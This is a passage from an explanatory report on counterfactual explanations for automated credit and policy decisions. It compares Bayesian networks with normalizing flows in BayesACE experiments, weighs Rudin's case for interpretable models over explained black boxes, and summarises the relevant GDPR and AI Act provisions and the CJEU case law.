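An applicant with 20 yes/no features can never change more than 20 of them, so the exponential factor doesn't mean that she might have to make exponentially many changes. The factor can get so large only because the algorithm may fail to reach the wanted score at all, even though some change would achieve it. For the distance alone, Artelt and colleagues cite an earlier and milder result for ReLU networks, that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a change within a factor of about ln n of the smallest, where n is the number of neurons. For 1,000 neurons, this factor is 6.9.

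These are all worst-case results, and a bank's model may be much easier to search than one that encodes a logic puzzle. With three yes/no features, as in the loan network, a program can check all eight combinations. Artelt and colleagues recommend looking for a reasonable counterfactual rather than the best one, except in applications that need an exact answer, where the difficulty may rule out some kinds of model. But if a heuristic search finds no counterfactual, the bank shouldn't tell the applicant that nothing would have helped.

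The theorems don't cover DAACE's search over continuous features. Artelt and colleagues call that area largely unexplored and found no complexity results for counterfactuals that take causes into account.

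## What was gained and lost when a Bayesian network replaced a normalizing flow?

Valero-Leal and colleagues ran the same path search with a normalizing flow and with a Bayesian network, on artificial data whose true density they knew. They then used the network to suggest how US counties could improve their environment. The flow fitted the data better in both cases, so the experiments give some idea of how much worse a readable graph fits.

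### Tests with a known density

The true density of real data is unknown, so Valero-Leal and colleagues constructed one to check against. They took 15 public classification data sets with 4 to 54 numerical features. For each, they placed a small normal distribution on every case in a large sample, treated the sum as the true density, and drew 15,000 to 50,000 new cases from it.

They compared seven algorithms:

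- DAACE, the path search through the whole feature space, with the true density, with a flow, and with a Bayesian network (BayesACE)
- FACE, which builds its path from past cases, with the true density, with a flow, and with no density in its link costs
- the nearest-case search of Wachter and colleagues

Each algorithm looked for 15 counterfactuals per data set under each of 24 combinations of settings, 5,400 in total. Valero-Leal and colleagues calculated the cost of every path under the true density, whichever algorithm had found it. Costs differ widely between data sets, so they standardized each cost by subtracting the mean of the seven algorithms and dividing by their standard deviation. A score below 0 means a lower-cost path than average.

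BayesACE and DAACE with a flow differ only in their density model, so they give the most direct comparison. The flow fitted the data significantly better and led to lower-cost paths. DAACE with a flow even found lower-cost paths than FACE did with the true density.

BayesACE had a median cost of −0.07, against 0.08 for FACE with a flow, and the difference was not statistically significant. The two algorithms also search differently, so this result does not show that the network and the flow are equally good. FACE could choose only among 1,000 sampled cases, while BayesACE could use any point in the feature space, and this better search probably made up for the network being a worse density model than the flow.

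BayesACE did better than FACE when the penalty for crossing sparse regions was low, and worse when it was high. This makes sense because a high penalty magnifies any error in the estimated density. The network assumes straight-line relationships with normal errors, and Valero-Leal and colleagues had confirmed that none of the 15 data sets was normally distributed.

BayesACE sometimes had the lower median even where FACE ranked significantly better. Valero-Leal and colleagues suspect that BayesACE's weaker density estimate sometimes kept it from finding a good counterfactual, but that the ones it did find were better on average. If so, the median overstates how well BayesACE would work for a bank, which would have to give every refused applicant an answer.

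The network had practical advantages. BayesACE ran faster than DAACE with a flow, and at the lowest penalty its paths changed fewer features than those of FACE (a standardized median of −0.16 against 0.64). The network was also easier to set up. To tune the flow for each data set, Valero-Leal and colleagues tested 50 combinations of settings with ten-fold cross-validation, or about 500 training runs.

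These results all come from continuous numerical data. Valero-Leal and colleagues removed every feature with fewer than 20 distinct values, so the tests included no yes-or-no features, such as whether someone owns a home.

### The price of a readable graph

The second experiment used the Environmental Quality Index of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), with data from 2006 to 2010. The index covers five domains: air, water, land, infrastructure and sociodemographic conditions. The agency combines each domain's variables into a domain index, and the five domain indices into an overall index. Valero-Leal and colleagues kept 3,142 counties and 126 of the 139 variables, and divided the counties into seven quality classes.

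An algorithm learned the network, but much of its structure was set by hand. The overall index had to point to all five domain indices and could not point to any individual variable. Variables from different domains could not be connected, and no variable could have more than three parents. These rules keep the graph simple and close to how the agency calculates its indices.

| Density model | Mean log-likelihood per county | Gap to the flow |
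|---|---|---|
| Network, at most three parents | −137.89 | 38.96 |
| Network, no limit on parents | −123.35 | 24.42 |
| Normalizing flow (RealNVP) | −98.93 | 0 |

Making the model readable therefore lost 39.0 nats per county, where a nat is one unit of natural logarithm. The limit on parents accounts for 14.5 of these. The other 24.4 come from the remaining rules and the straight-line form of the local distributions, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

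A gap of 39 nats means that the flow's density is typically about 8 · 10¹⁶ times as high as the network's. The ratio is this large because the gap adds up over 126 variables. The average gap is 0.31 nats per variable, which corresponds to a density 1.36 times as high.

The 39 nats may also be an inexact measure of what was lost by replacing the flow. Valero-Leal and colleagues don't say whether they calculated the averages on counties held out of training. If they used the training counties, the flow's advantage may be partly overfitting, since a flow has far more adjustable weights than the network and there are only 3,142 counties.

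Some of the gap may also come from the domain indices, which the agency calculates as weighted sums of each domain's variables. The variables nearly determine the index, but a network with at most three parents per node generally can't represent a sum of dozens of terms. The model doesn't need to learn these sums from data.

The average gap also doesn't measure how much worse the advice is. If the network underrated every county by the same amount, it would still rank them correctly. The advice gets worse when the network underrates some kinds of county more than others, and the tests with a known density are better evidence about whether it does.

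### What the graph revealed about the counties

In the learned graph, the arrows from the overall index to air, water, land and infrastructure have positive coefficients, and the arrow to the sociodemographic index has a negative one. Improving a county's overall environmental quality can therefore coincide with worse sociodemographic conditions. An official could see this from the graph before running any search.

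The recommended changes show the same pattern in cities. BayesACE tended to recommend cases with a slightly lower sociodemographic index for highly urbanized counties and cases with a higher index for rural ones. The index depended most on the share of vacant homes, the median home value and the rate of home ownership. Valero-Leal and colleagues conclude that a policy that looks good on the overall index could make housing worse, and that a search that ignores probability density might not reveal this.

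This is a useful warning for a policymaker, but it doesn't predict how home values would change if a county cleaned up its water. The data cover only a few years, including the US housing crash. The overall index is also a weighted sum of the five domain indices, so the arrows between them partly reflect the agency's formula.

Valero-Leal and colleagues looked at three counties in more detail, all in class 3, and searched for a way to class 1:

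- **Los Angeles:** BayesACE's recommended case had a sociodemographic index 1.9 lower, while FACE's was 0.6 higher. Both would mainly improve water and infrastructure.
- **New York:** BayesACE and FACE both gave a lower sociodemographic index, by 2.7 and 3.7, and both put air quality first. The nearest-case search gave a drop of 5.7.
- **Conejos, a rural county in Colorado:** BayesACE recommended better infrastructure, land and water, without lowering any index.

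Valero-Leal and colleagues think that FACE's increase for Los Angeles may be unrealistic, because BayesACE found an easier path and because FACE also gave a decrease at higher penalties. The second reason gives their view some support. The first is weaker, since finding an easy path to one outcome doesn't show that another is unreachable.

### How far to trust the county results

Valero-Leal and colleagues left DAACE with a normalizing flow out of the county experiment because they considered interpretability essential there. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a flow would lead to different advice under the same search. A flow could also have produced recommended cases with a lower sociodemographic index, but it would not have provided the Bayesian network's graph.

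Valero-Leal and colleagues had no true density to compare against, so they still used the flow to score all paths. BayesACE scored better than FACE at penalties of 3 and 5, and worse at 10 and 15. The scoring should favor FACE, which used the same flow to choose its paths, so BayesACE's better scores at low penalties are more impressive than they look. But the detailed policy results mostly use a penalty of 5, where BayesACE does well.

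The flow also determined the minimum log-likelihood for a recommended case, −125.47. This threshold is 26.5 below the flow's average for real counties but 12.4 above the network's. If BayesACE applied the threshold to its own density, as the description of the method implies, it was much stricter for the network than for the flow.

The graph is readable because many possible arrows are missing, but the researchers ruled out most of those themselves. For example, the lack of an arrow between commuting time (an infrastructure variable) and home values (a sociodemographic one) comes from their assumptions rather than the data. The full graph was also too large to draw, so Valero-Leal and colleagues showed only eight variables per domain, 40 of the 126. They note that some variables seem unconnected in these partial drawings but are connected in the full graph.

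They also argue that the graph helps experts check what the model has learned. This is plausible, but they did not test it with any experts or officials. They describe the choice between BayesACE and DAACE as a trade-off between interpretability and performance.

Because the network was also the classifier, these experiments did not test how well BayesACE would explain an outside black box. For the counties, the agency's formula determines the true class, so anyone could recalculate the index of a recommended case and check whether it moves up two classes.

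### Other comparisons

A flow does not always fit tables of data better. Jiang, Simidjievski and Jamnik (2025), in *TabStruct*, compared 13 programs that learn from a real table and generate an artificial one, on 29 data sets. The programs included a Bayesian network, a normalizing flow and several diffusion models, which are neural networks that generate data by gradually removing noise. TabSyn is one of the diffusion models. The scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better:

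| How well the artificial data preserve | Bayesian network | Normalizing flow | TabSyn |
|---|---|---|---|
| The distribution of each column (23 real data sets) | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| Relationships between pairs of columns (same) | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.51 |
| The ability to predict each column from all the others (same) | 0.44 | 0.14 | 0.73 |
| Conditional independencies (6 data sets with a known graph) | 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.70 |

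The Bayesian network beat the flow on all four measures. These measures compare generated samples, not log-likelihoods, so the results don't contradict the county figures, but they suggest that the flow's advantage depends on the data. Flows are built for continuous features and usually need plenty of data, whereas Jiang and colleagues deliberately chose difficult data sets, some with only a few hundred cases, and included categories as well as amounts.

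In the last row, which uses data with a known graph, a diffusion model preserved the independencies twice as well as a Bayesian network, even though Bayesian networks are designed to represent independencies and the diffusion model has no readable graph. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of learning graphs with more than about ten features.

Other neural density models can outperform flows. *Effortless, Simulation-Efficient Bayesian Inference using Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) compared TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on a huge number of artificial tables, with a more flexible type of flow than RealNVP. With 1,000 training cases, TabPFN had the better log-likelihood on all four data sets. The 39 nats measure the gap to one particular flow, and a better neural model might widen it.

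A model can also keep a graph and fit as well as a flow. On standard benchmarks, Wehenkel and Louppe's graphical flows matched the most popular flow architectures with a single transformation step. But they didn't penalize extra arrows in these tests, so nothing encouraged the graphs to stay sparse enough to read.

### Letting some relationships bend

Valero-Leal and colleagues suggest semiparametric Bayesian networks as a remedy for the poor fit but didn't try them. Each node either keeps the straight-line form or uses a flexible estimate that follows the data. Scutari (2022), in *Comments on: Hybrid Semiparametric Bayesian Networks*, agrees that this removes a key limitation of the usual networks, but warns that flexibility can bring overfitting, instability and more settings to tune.

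The standard flexible option is a kernel density estimate, which places a small bump on every training case and averages the bumps. For a variable y with given parents, the network divides one such estimate by another:

p(y given parents) = p(y, parents) / p(parents).

Bumps that are too wide blur real detail, such as two separate groups of earners, while bumps that are too narrow reproduce noise. Alejandre, Bielza and Larrañaga (2025) found in *Bandwidth Selectors on Semiparametric Bayesian Networks* that the default rule for choosing the width, which assumes normal data, tends to blur detail and stops improving as the data grow. Choosing the width by cross-validation generally worked better, especially with large samples.

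A sparse graph can also make kernel estimates more accurate, because each estimate involves fewer variables. With N cases and d variables, the average squared error shrinks at best in proportion to N^(−4/(d+4)), so halving it takes 2^((d+4)/4) times as many cases. That is 4 times as many for a node with three parents (d = 4), but about 6 billion times as many for all 126 county variables at once. A straight-line model needs only twice as many cases, if the relationship really is straight.

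The newest version, from *Dirichlet Process Mixtures within Semiparametric Bayesian Networks*, replaces the bumps with clusters of similar cases. Each cluster has a single distribution, and the number of clusters adapts to the data. Alejandre, Larrañaga and Bielza (2026) tested this on artificial data from networks of 5, 10 and 15 variables, using the correct graph. In 59 of 60 settings, a version of the new method had the lowest median error in log-likelihood. In one setting with 15 variables and 10,000 training cases, the error was about 0.29 nats per case, down from about 0.51 with the best earlier network.

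The new networks also calculated densities roughly 100 to 1,000 times faster than the earlier ones. This speed matters for a method like BayesACE, which may evaluate up to 100,000 candidate paths for one applicant. The new networks fitted best on most real data sets too, although kernel estimates with cross-validated widths fitted better on four.

None of these tests included a flow, so we can't tell how much of the 39 nats such a network would recover. Larrañaga and Bielza also co-wrote the BayesACE paper, so a comparison by another group would be valuable.

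The network with the best density fit doesn't always have the most accurate graph. When Alejandre and colleagues had the algorithms learn the graph as well, the cluster-based networks came closest to the true graph in 28 of the 41 settings that had a clear winner. Kernel estimates with the default width came closest in 12 others, but didn't have the best density fit in any of them. In one setting with five variables and 100,000 cases, a bank choosing by log-likelihood would have picked a network six changes away from the true graph, while the default-width kernel estimates typically recovered it exactly.

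The flexible nodes are also harder to read. A straight-line node with three parents has only five numbers. A kernel estimate has one bump for each training case, so it keeps the customer records that DAACE was designed to avoid keeping. With 20 clusters, the same node needs around 300 numbers, which is compact but still too many for a loan officer to interpret directly. Some nodes may stay readable, because the learning algorithm can keep the straight-line form where it predicts held-out cases well enough. For the others, an analyst can plot how the distribution changes with one parent at a time.

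## Why does Rudin say that high-stakes decisions should not rest on explained black boxes?

Valero-Leal and colleagues accepted a worse fit in exchange for a readable density model. Rudin argues that people who build predictive models rarely have to make this trade. Her argument covers high-stakes decisions, such as those about bail, medical treatment and credit, and it has six premises:

1. When the data consist of meaningful features, an interpretable model can usually predict about as well as a black box.
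2. A post-hoc explanation can't match everything the black box computes, because if it did, it could replace the black box.
3. Even a correct explanation may leave out too much to be useful.
4. People find it hard to combine a black box's output with facts that are not in its data.
5. A black box with a separate explanation makes the decision process more complicated, and so more prone to human error.
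6. Companies profit from secret models and don't bear the harm when a prediction is wrong.

Rudin concludes that people should base high-stakes decisions on interpretable models, and that policymakers should not accept a black box unless someone has seriously tried to build an interpretable model.

Rudin's argument depends mostly on the premise that an interpretable model can be as accurate as a black box. If that is true for a particular decision, the other premises only have to show that an explained black box is somewhat worse in other respects. Otherwise, the drawbacks they describe have to be weighed against better predictions, and a hospital might reasonably accept them for a model that misses fewer tumors. Rudin allows that some high-stakes application may need a black box, but says she has not found one in her work on healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance. Her broad definition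 of interpretability also makes it easier for a model to qualify as interpretable.

### Explanations that leave out too much

Rudin's main example is the saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that mattered most to a classifier. She shows two maps for the same photograph, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". They look essentially the same, because saliency maps tend to pick out edges whatever the label. A map can show which parts of the image a network didn't use, but not how it used the rest. Researchers often publish only the map for the correct label. Rudin considers this misleading, because the maps could look just as convincing for a classifier that is always wrong.

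A bank's explanation would have the same gap if it told every applicant that income and debt counted most. In the loan network this is true for both approved and refused applicants, so nobody learns anything about their own case. A counterfactual avoids this problem because it describes a change and its result. The objection therefore applies mainly to explanations that list the factors that mattered without giving their effects.

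For images, Rudin recommends a neural network that compares parts of a new picture with parts of its training pictures. It might classify a bird as a clay-colored sparrow by adding up how closely the head, throat and feathers resemble stored examples. It displays the examples it used in this calculation. However, the network learns its own measure of similarity, so a viewer can see which parts it matched but not necessarily why it counted them as alike.

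### Facts outside the data

COMPAS, the secret risk score that US courts use, does not factor in how serious the current charge is. Judges are supposed to account for that themselves, but Rudin suspects that many don't know the score leaves it out. Those who do know still have to guess how far to adjust the score.

With a published list of inputs, judges could see what the score leaves out, even if the model were too complicated to follow. Deciding how much to adjust for a missing factor is harder, because it depends on what the score already reflects. If people with long criminal records also tend to face more serious charges, a judge who adds the full weight of the charge will count some of the risk twice.

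Bayesian networks are well suited to this problem. Suppose a loan officer learns that an applicant with no steady job, a low income and high debt will start a steady job next month. The applicant's current data give a repayment probability of 0.3. The officer can enter a steady job, leave income unspecified and keep the high debt, which gives 0.8 · 0.8 + 0.2 · 0.3 = 0.70, just enough to meet the bank's cut-off. This assumes that the new job will pay as well as other borrowers' steady jobs, an assumption the officer can see and question. The officer must still use judgment for a fact with no node in the network, such as a guarantee from a relative, but knows that it should raise the 0.3 in the repayment table and that the table doesn't already account for it.

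### Errors on long forms

Computing a COMPAS score takes more than 130 items of information. Rudin reports that typing errors seem to be common and have sometimes determined who got bail. If each of 130 items has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the share of forms with at least one mistake is

1 − 0.99¹³⁰ = 0.73.

For a model with three inputs, such as age, sex and number of past offenses, the share is 3%. Rudin adds that such errors are unfair even if they cancel out on average, because two identical people may get different decisions by chance.

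The 73% doesn't measure how many decisions are wrong. One wrong item out of 130 may hardly change the score, while a wrong number of past offenses in a three-input model could easily change the result. The calculation is also an argument against long forms rather than black boxes. Wachter and colleagues' neural network for predicting law students' grades had only three inputs, and COMPAS would still need 130 items even if its owner published it and people could understand it.

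Publication would also let a defendant recalculate the score and find the mistake. With a black box and a separate explanation, someone who suspects an error has to troubleshoot two models instead of one.

### What a change costs the applicant

Rudin disagrees with people who defend black boxes by saying that counterfactual explanations are sufficient and let the owner keep the model secret. She replies that there is usually more than one counterfactual. A loan applicant might qualify by reducing her debt by $5,000 and increasing her savings by 50%, or by finding a job that pays $500 more per week. The bank should show her whichever is easiest for her, but it doesn't know which that is. Asking her is difficult, and her answer may change later, for example if a raise turns out to be harder to get than she thought.

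This is a good objection to giving people a single counterfactual. It less clearly favors interpretable models, which also contain no information about how hard each change would be for the applicant. With an interpretable model, though, she can look for the easiest change herself, and look again if her first plan fails. In the loan network, a refused applicant who learns that either a high income or low debt is enough knows enough to choose between them. A bank with a black box could provide some of this advantage by listing several counterfactuals, or by letting applicants enter how hard each change would be for them, as FACE does.

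Counterfactuals can also fill a gap in Rudin's alternative. She suggests that a lending model could have hundreds of grounds for refusal and still be easy to explain, because the bank has to show an applicant only one ground that applies to her. But if a second ground applies, the applicant could fix the first problem and be refused again. A valid counterfactual would have included changes that address both grounds.

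### Who profits and who is harmed

A company that charges for each prediction could lose its income if customers could read the model and apply it themselves. Rudin says that COMPAS is no more accurate than a list of three rules, but a company has no obvious way to make money from three rules that anyone can copy. A bad prediction harms someone else, such as a prisoner who serves years too long because of a mistake in a score, while the company that designed the score is unaffected. She compares this situation to that of the credit rating agencies that helped to cause the 2008 financial crisis.

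Her other example is BreezoMeter, a company whose air quality model Google used during the 2018 California wildfires. The model rated the air as ideal for outdoor activities when other models rated it dangerous and people were reporting ash on their cars. The US Environmental Protection Agency had a free, well-tested index that would have been reliable. Outsiders can't find out what went wrong because BreezoMeter's model is secret. The case is therefore strong evidence against secrecy, but it doesn't show that the model's complexity was at fault.

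Rudin argues that secrecy leads to complexity because competitors can easily reverse-engineer a model with few parts, which gives a company that wants to protect its model an incentive to make it complicated. This seems right for companies that sell predictions. It applies less to a bank that builds a model for its own use, since the bank loses money when it misjudges a borrower. Even then, the bank feels the loss from a borrower who defaults much more directly than the profit it misses by refusing someone who would have repaid.

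### The case for black boxes

Rudin considers four reasons for keeping black boxes, apart from counterfactuals, and her replies are not equally convincing.

Rudin calls trade secrets a major obstacle that only policy can remove. She suggests paying developers a lump sum for an interpretable model and then releasing it to the public, which might attract universities and charitable foundations. This could work well for bail and parole, where the state is the customer and every court can use the same model. It is harder to see who would pay for a public model in consumer credit, where lenders compete partly by judging risk better than their rivals.

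If people know how a model works, they may game it by changing their data to get a better score. Rudin replies that a model that people can game was probably badly designed, and that raising one's credit score should mean becoming more creditworthy. But she also says that purely predictive models don't represent causes. A model can predict well from a feature that is only correlated with repayment, and applicants who learn about the feature can then change it without becoming more likely to repay. For example, if a bank used a steady job as a sign of high income, some applicants might take a job for a month to get the loan. Rudin's reply works for features that people can't fake, such as age, and for features that affect the outcome. For other features, publishing the model could make it less accurate. Keeping the model secret wouldn't fully prevent gaming, because every counterfactual explanation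 that the bank gives also reveals something about how to pass.

Black boxes may find patterns that nobody thought to look for, but Rudin argues that if a pattern is important enough to improve a black box's predictions, an interpretable model might find it too. She admits that this depends on the researcher's skill, so it isn't guaranteed. She also accepts black boxes as a research tool, for example to establish what accuracy is possible. Hidden patterns aren't always useful, though. In one of her examples, a neural network that analyzed X-rays had picked up on the word "portable" in the image, which described the equipment and not the patient.

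Interpretable models take more expertise and often more computation. Finding the best short model is a hard optimization problem, although algorithms have improved. One of Rudin's collaborators spent months trying to build a medical scoring system by hand, and Rudin reports that software can now solve such problems within minutes. She argues that an analyst's time costs less than a flawed model in a high-stakes setting. That is convincing if we count the effects on everyone, but the developer pays for the analyst and other people bear most of the harm. She also acknowledges that many organizations have nobody with the right training. Her argument therefore supports her case for regulation better than it supports leaving the choice to developers.

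### Two proposed rules

Rudin's stronger proposal would bar anyone from deploying a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. Selling a black box when an equally accurate interpretable model is available could count as false advertising. She warns that applying the rule too broadly might discourage companies from developing useful models.

The terms "exists" and "the same" are hard to apply. A company can't easily prove that nobody could build a good interpretable model, so a regulator would have to specify how hard the company must try. The regulator would also need to allow a margin of error when comparing performance. Suppose a black box gets 70% of 1,000 test cases right and an interpretable model gets 69%. If exactly one model is right in 100 of these cases, the standard error of the difference is about one percentage point, so the regulator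 can't tell from this test whether the black box is really better.

Her weaker proposal would require organizations introducing a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. The developer would then have to at least try the alternatives, and customers and critics could decide whether any gain in accuracy justifies the black box. This rule is easier to enforce than her stronger proposal, but it is also easier to evade. Rudin complains that machine learning researchers have an incentive to tune their own method carefully and competing methods poorly, because journals and conferences often reject papers that report little improvement. A company selling a black box would have the same incentive. The rule would work much better if outsiders could also test their own models on the company's data, though this raises privacy problems when the data is personal.

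### What EU law requires

Neither proposal is part of EU law. The closest provisions are in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the AI Act:

| Rule | What it requires | Does it require an interpretable model? |
|---|---|---|
| Rudin's stronger proposal | No black box where an equally accurate interpretable model exists | Yes, where one exists |
| Rudin's weaker proposal | A report on the accuracy of interpretable methods | No |
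| GDPR, Article 15 | Meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision | No |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Limits on fully automated decisions, and safeguards where they are allowed | No |
| AI Act, Article 13 | A high-risk system transparent enough for its user to interpret the output | No |
| AI Act, Article 86 | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | No |

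Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organization that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Mondaq, a legal commentary website, notes that the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) interpreted the article broadly in 2023, so that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender or other third party "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into a contract.

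In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, the CJEU explained what a person can demand under Article 15. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The credit agency argued that trade secrecy meant it did not have to tell her more than it already had. It had said that it gave certain data about her "equal weighting", and it had sent her a score that showed very good credit standing, although the actual assessment had led to the refusal. If the Austrian court's account is right, the explanation did not match the decision.

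The CJEU ruled that she has a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The company must explain the calculation even if it is complex. For a credit profile, it may be enough to tell the person to what extent different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

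Rudin had complained that nobody knew whether an explanation under the GDPR had to be accurate, complete or faithful to the model. The ruling's words "actually applied" go some way towards requiring faithfulness, so an imitation model that reaches the same outputs from different features would probably be inadequate. On completeness, the court accepted a form of explanation that Rudin considers insufficient. The ruling also implies that an interpretable model doesn't automatically satisfy the law. A list of three rules probably needs no further explanation, but a bank that sent applicants a long scoring formula might have to explain it in plain words.

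The court ruled that a company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests in the individual case. Austria could not keep a law that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake. The procedure lets an independent body check an explanation without making the model public. It addresses Rudin's concern about secrecy, but does not help the authority understand a model that is too complicated to follow.

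The GDPR may change. EDRi (2026), a digital rights group, warned that a European Commission proposal would move Article 22 away from being a prohibition with limited exceptions. According to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, a draft compromise between member states dropped the change to Article 22. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) reported in mid-November on how the wider GDPR changes, then still a proposal, might affect workers.

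The AI Act's provisions apply to "high-risk" systems, which include credit scoring. Article 13 comes closest to Rudin's position because it concerns the system's design, not just what people are told afterwards. But it requires that the organization using the system can interpret its *output*, and a black box with a good explanation tool might meet that standard. According to the guide *EU AI Act Article 86*, the developer's instructions under Article 13 should give the bank the information it needs to explain a decision to the applicant.

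Article 86 gives the applicant her own right to an explanation from the bank. The text, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 86*, covers decisions made "on the basis of" a system's output, so it applies even if a loan officer makes the final decision. It applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so an applicant rejected automatically would probably rely on the GDPR first.

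An amendment to the Act has postponed most of the rules on high-risk systems. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The final text from the Council of the EU (2026) delays Article 13 until 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It doesn't postpone Article 86, which has officially applied since 2 August 2026. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk were postponed, so an applicant may be unable to use it until December 2027.

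Even then, the Act will cover high-risk systems already in use only if their design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such changes. A bank that keeps its old scoring model could remain exempt from the Act for years, but it would still have to provide explanations under the GDPR.

None of these four provisions calls for interpretable models, although Němeček and colleagues described rules on credit as already doing so. The provisions may still encourage banks to use such models, because a bank that understands its own model will find it easier and cheaper to explain thousands of decisions correctly.

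### Does the argument carry over to density models?

Rudin's argument is about predictive models, and she does not discuss density models that help choose explanations. Whether her premises apply to those models depends on how the density is used. In FACE and BayesACE, the density helps determine which valid counterfactual the applicant sees, while a density floor only filters candidates.

Most of Rudin's argument still applies when the density determines which explanation the applicant gets. She may spend years following the advice, and she is the one harmed if a different route would have been easier. The bank has little reason to notice, because following the counterfactual would still get her the loan. A loan officer who knows that a figure is outdated can correct it in a Bayesian network but not in a normalizing flow. Small errors in the density can also change which path the search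 selects, and the search tends to favor regions where the model overestimates the density.

The law may offer less protection here than it does for the decision itself. The CJEU's ruling concerns how a company used someone's data to reach a result such as a credit profile. A density model that only selects the explanation does not help produce that result, so it is unclear whether an applicant could demand to know why the bank showed her one counterfactual rather than another.

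The argument is weaker where the density only filters candidates. A low floor removes cases so unusual that most reasonable density models would reject them, and an error matters only for candidates near the floor. The bank can also keep a list of what the filter removed and have someone review a sample, even if no one can interpret the model.

A strict floor, however, may leave so few candidates that the filter in effect determines the result. Suppose the bank sets the floor at a log-likelihood of −3.5. In the loan network, getting a higher income without a steady job has a log-likelihood of −3.73, so the search drops it. If 40% of people without steady jobs now have high incomes, instead of the 20% in the table, the correct value is −3.04 and the option should have stayed. The applicant would still get valid advice, because reducing her debt would pass the floor either way, but she would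 never hear about the option that might have suited her better. Artelt and Hammer's usual floor, the median density, is strict enough for this to be a concern.

Rudin's premise about accuracy applies least well to density models. She can recommend interpretable predictive models because she thinks they are usually as accurate as black boxes, but the network for US counties fitted much worse than the flow. A rule against black-box density models when there is an interpretable one "with the same level of performance" would therefore have allowed the flow, at least if performance means log-likelihood. The quality of the advice matters to applicants, and the network may be less far behind the flow by that measure.

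A mistake in a density model can't make a counterfactual false, because the bank can still check the counterfactual against the decision model. So opacity seems less serious in a density model than in a model that decides who gets a loan, even if both affect the same person.

A readable density model also doesn't remove Rudin's objection to the model it helps to explain. If the bank's decision model is a black box, adding a Bayesian network means the bank has one more model to maintain, and the reason for the refusal is still hidden. But a Bayesian network can itself be the classifier, as it was in Valero-Leal and colleagues' experiments. If such a network predicts repayment about as well as the black box, Rudin's argument implies that the bank should use the network to make the decision.

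## Do interpretable models have to be less accurate?

Rudin limits her claim about accuracy to structured data with meaningful features, meaning tables whose columns stand for something, like income or past arrests. For such data, she writes, there is "often no significant difference in performance" between complex classifiers, such as deep neural networks, and much simpler ones, such as logistic regression or a short list of rules. The comparison applies "after preprocessing", once an analyst has cleaned the data and constructed sensible features.

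Rudin (2025) goes further in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, arguing that very sparse models perform about as well as black boxes on *most* tables with noisy outcomes. Outcomes are noisy if they can differ between two people with identical features. For example, one of two such borrowers may lose their job and default.

### Rudin's evidence

Her best-known example is a list of three rules that an algorithm called CORELS found in data from Broward County, Florida:

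1. If the person is 18 to 20 and male, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offenses, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offenses, predict an arrest.

The list predicts no arrest for everyone else. Rudin reports that its rates of true and false positives and negatives were similar to those of COMPAS. But experts designed COMPAS by hand, so this result may only show that COMPAS is a weak baseline. She also cites studies that better support her claim, in which interpretable methods and standard machine learning methods predicted re-arrest about equally well for many types of crime.

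In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a competition that required entrants to build a black box that predicted credit default and then explain it. According to Rudin, interpretable models performed as well as black boxes on FICO's data. A team that included Rudin entered an interpretable model instead of a black box and won the FICO Recognition Prize.

Her third case is a project to predict failures in New York City's power grid, including manhole fires and explosions. The data included typed trouble tickets and cable records from the nineteenth century. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%.

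The finding is older than Rudin's work. In 2001 Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac (now FICO), reported that a readable scorecard had slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights. All of these cases involve outcomes that are hard to predict and predate the strongest models now available for tabular data.

### Error plus a charge for size

CORELS looks for the rule list f that minimises

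(share of training cases that f gets wrong) + λ · size(f),

where size(f) is the number of rules and λ is how much extra error the designer will accept to save one rule. With λ = 0.01, a rule has to lower the training error by at least one percentage point to be worth including.

In the loan network, predicting that everyone repays is wrong for 24.3% of borrowers. This prediction uses no rules, so its total is 0.243. The rule "if income is low and debt is high, predict default" reduces the error to 18.2%, and the penalty of 0.01 per rule brings the total to 0.192. A second rule about jobs can't improve on this, because the job is irrelevant to repayment once income is known. In a small sample it might appear to reduce the error by a fraction of a percentage point, but the penalty would outweigh that.

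The remaining 18.2% is noise. For example, 5% of borrowers with high income and low debt default anyway. No model that uses only job, income and debt can do better, so the one-rule list is both readable and as accurate as possible.

A high λ can still reduce accuracy. At λ = 0.07, the search would drop the rule because the rule lowers the error by only 6.1 points. The search would also drop useful rules in any data set where many patterns each contribute a little.

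CORELS uses theorems to rule out most rule lists without checking them, and it found the best list for Broward County in under a minute. Older methods such as CART, a decision tree algorithm from 1984, add one condition at a time, and Rudin says they might use 200 conditions where five would do. An analyst who gets a poor tree from CART can't tell whether a better small tree exists, whereas CORELS guarantees that no other rule list scores better on the chosen objective.

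### Why a simple model might be among the best

Rudin explains these results with an idea from the statistician Leo Breiman. In 2001 he described the "Rashomon effect", in which the Rashomon set (all models in a class within a small margin of the best) contains many different models. Breiman nevertheless believed that accurate models usually had to be complex, and called this the Occam dilemma. Rudin thinks the Rashomon effect makes the dilemma disappear:

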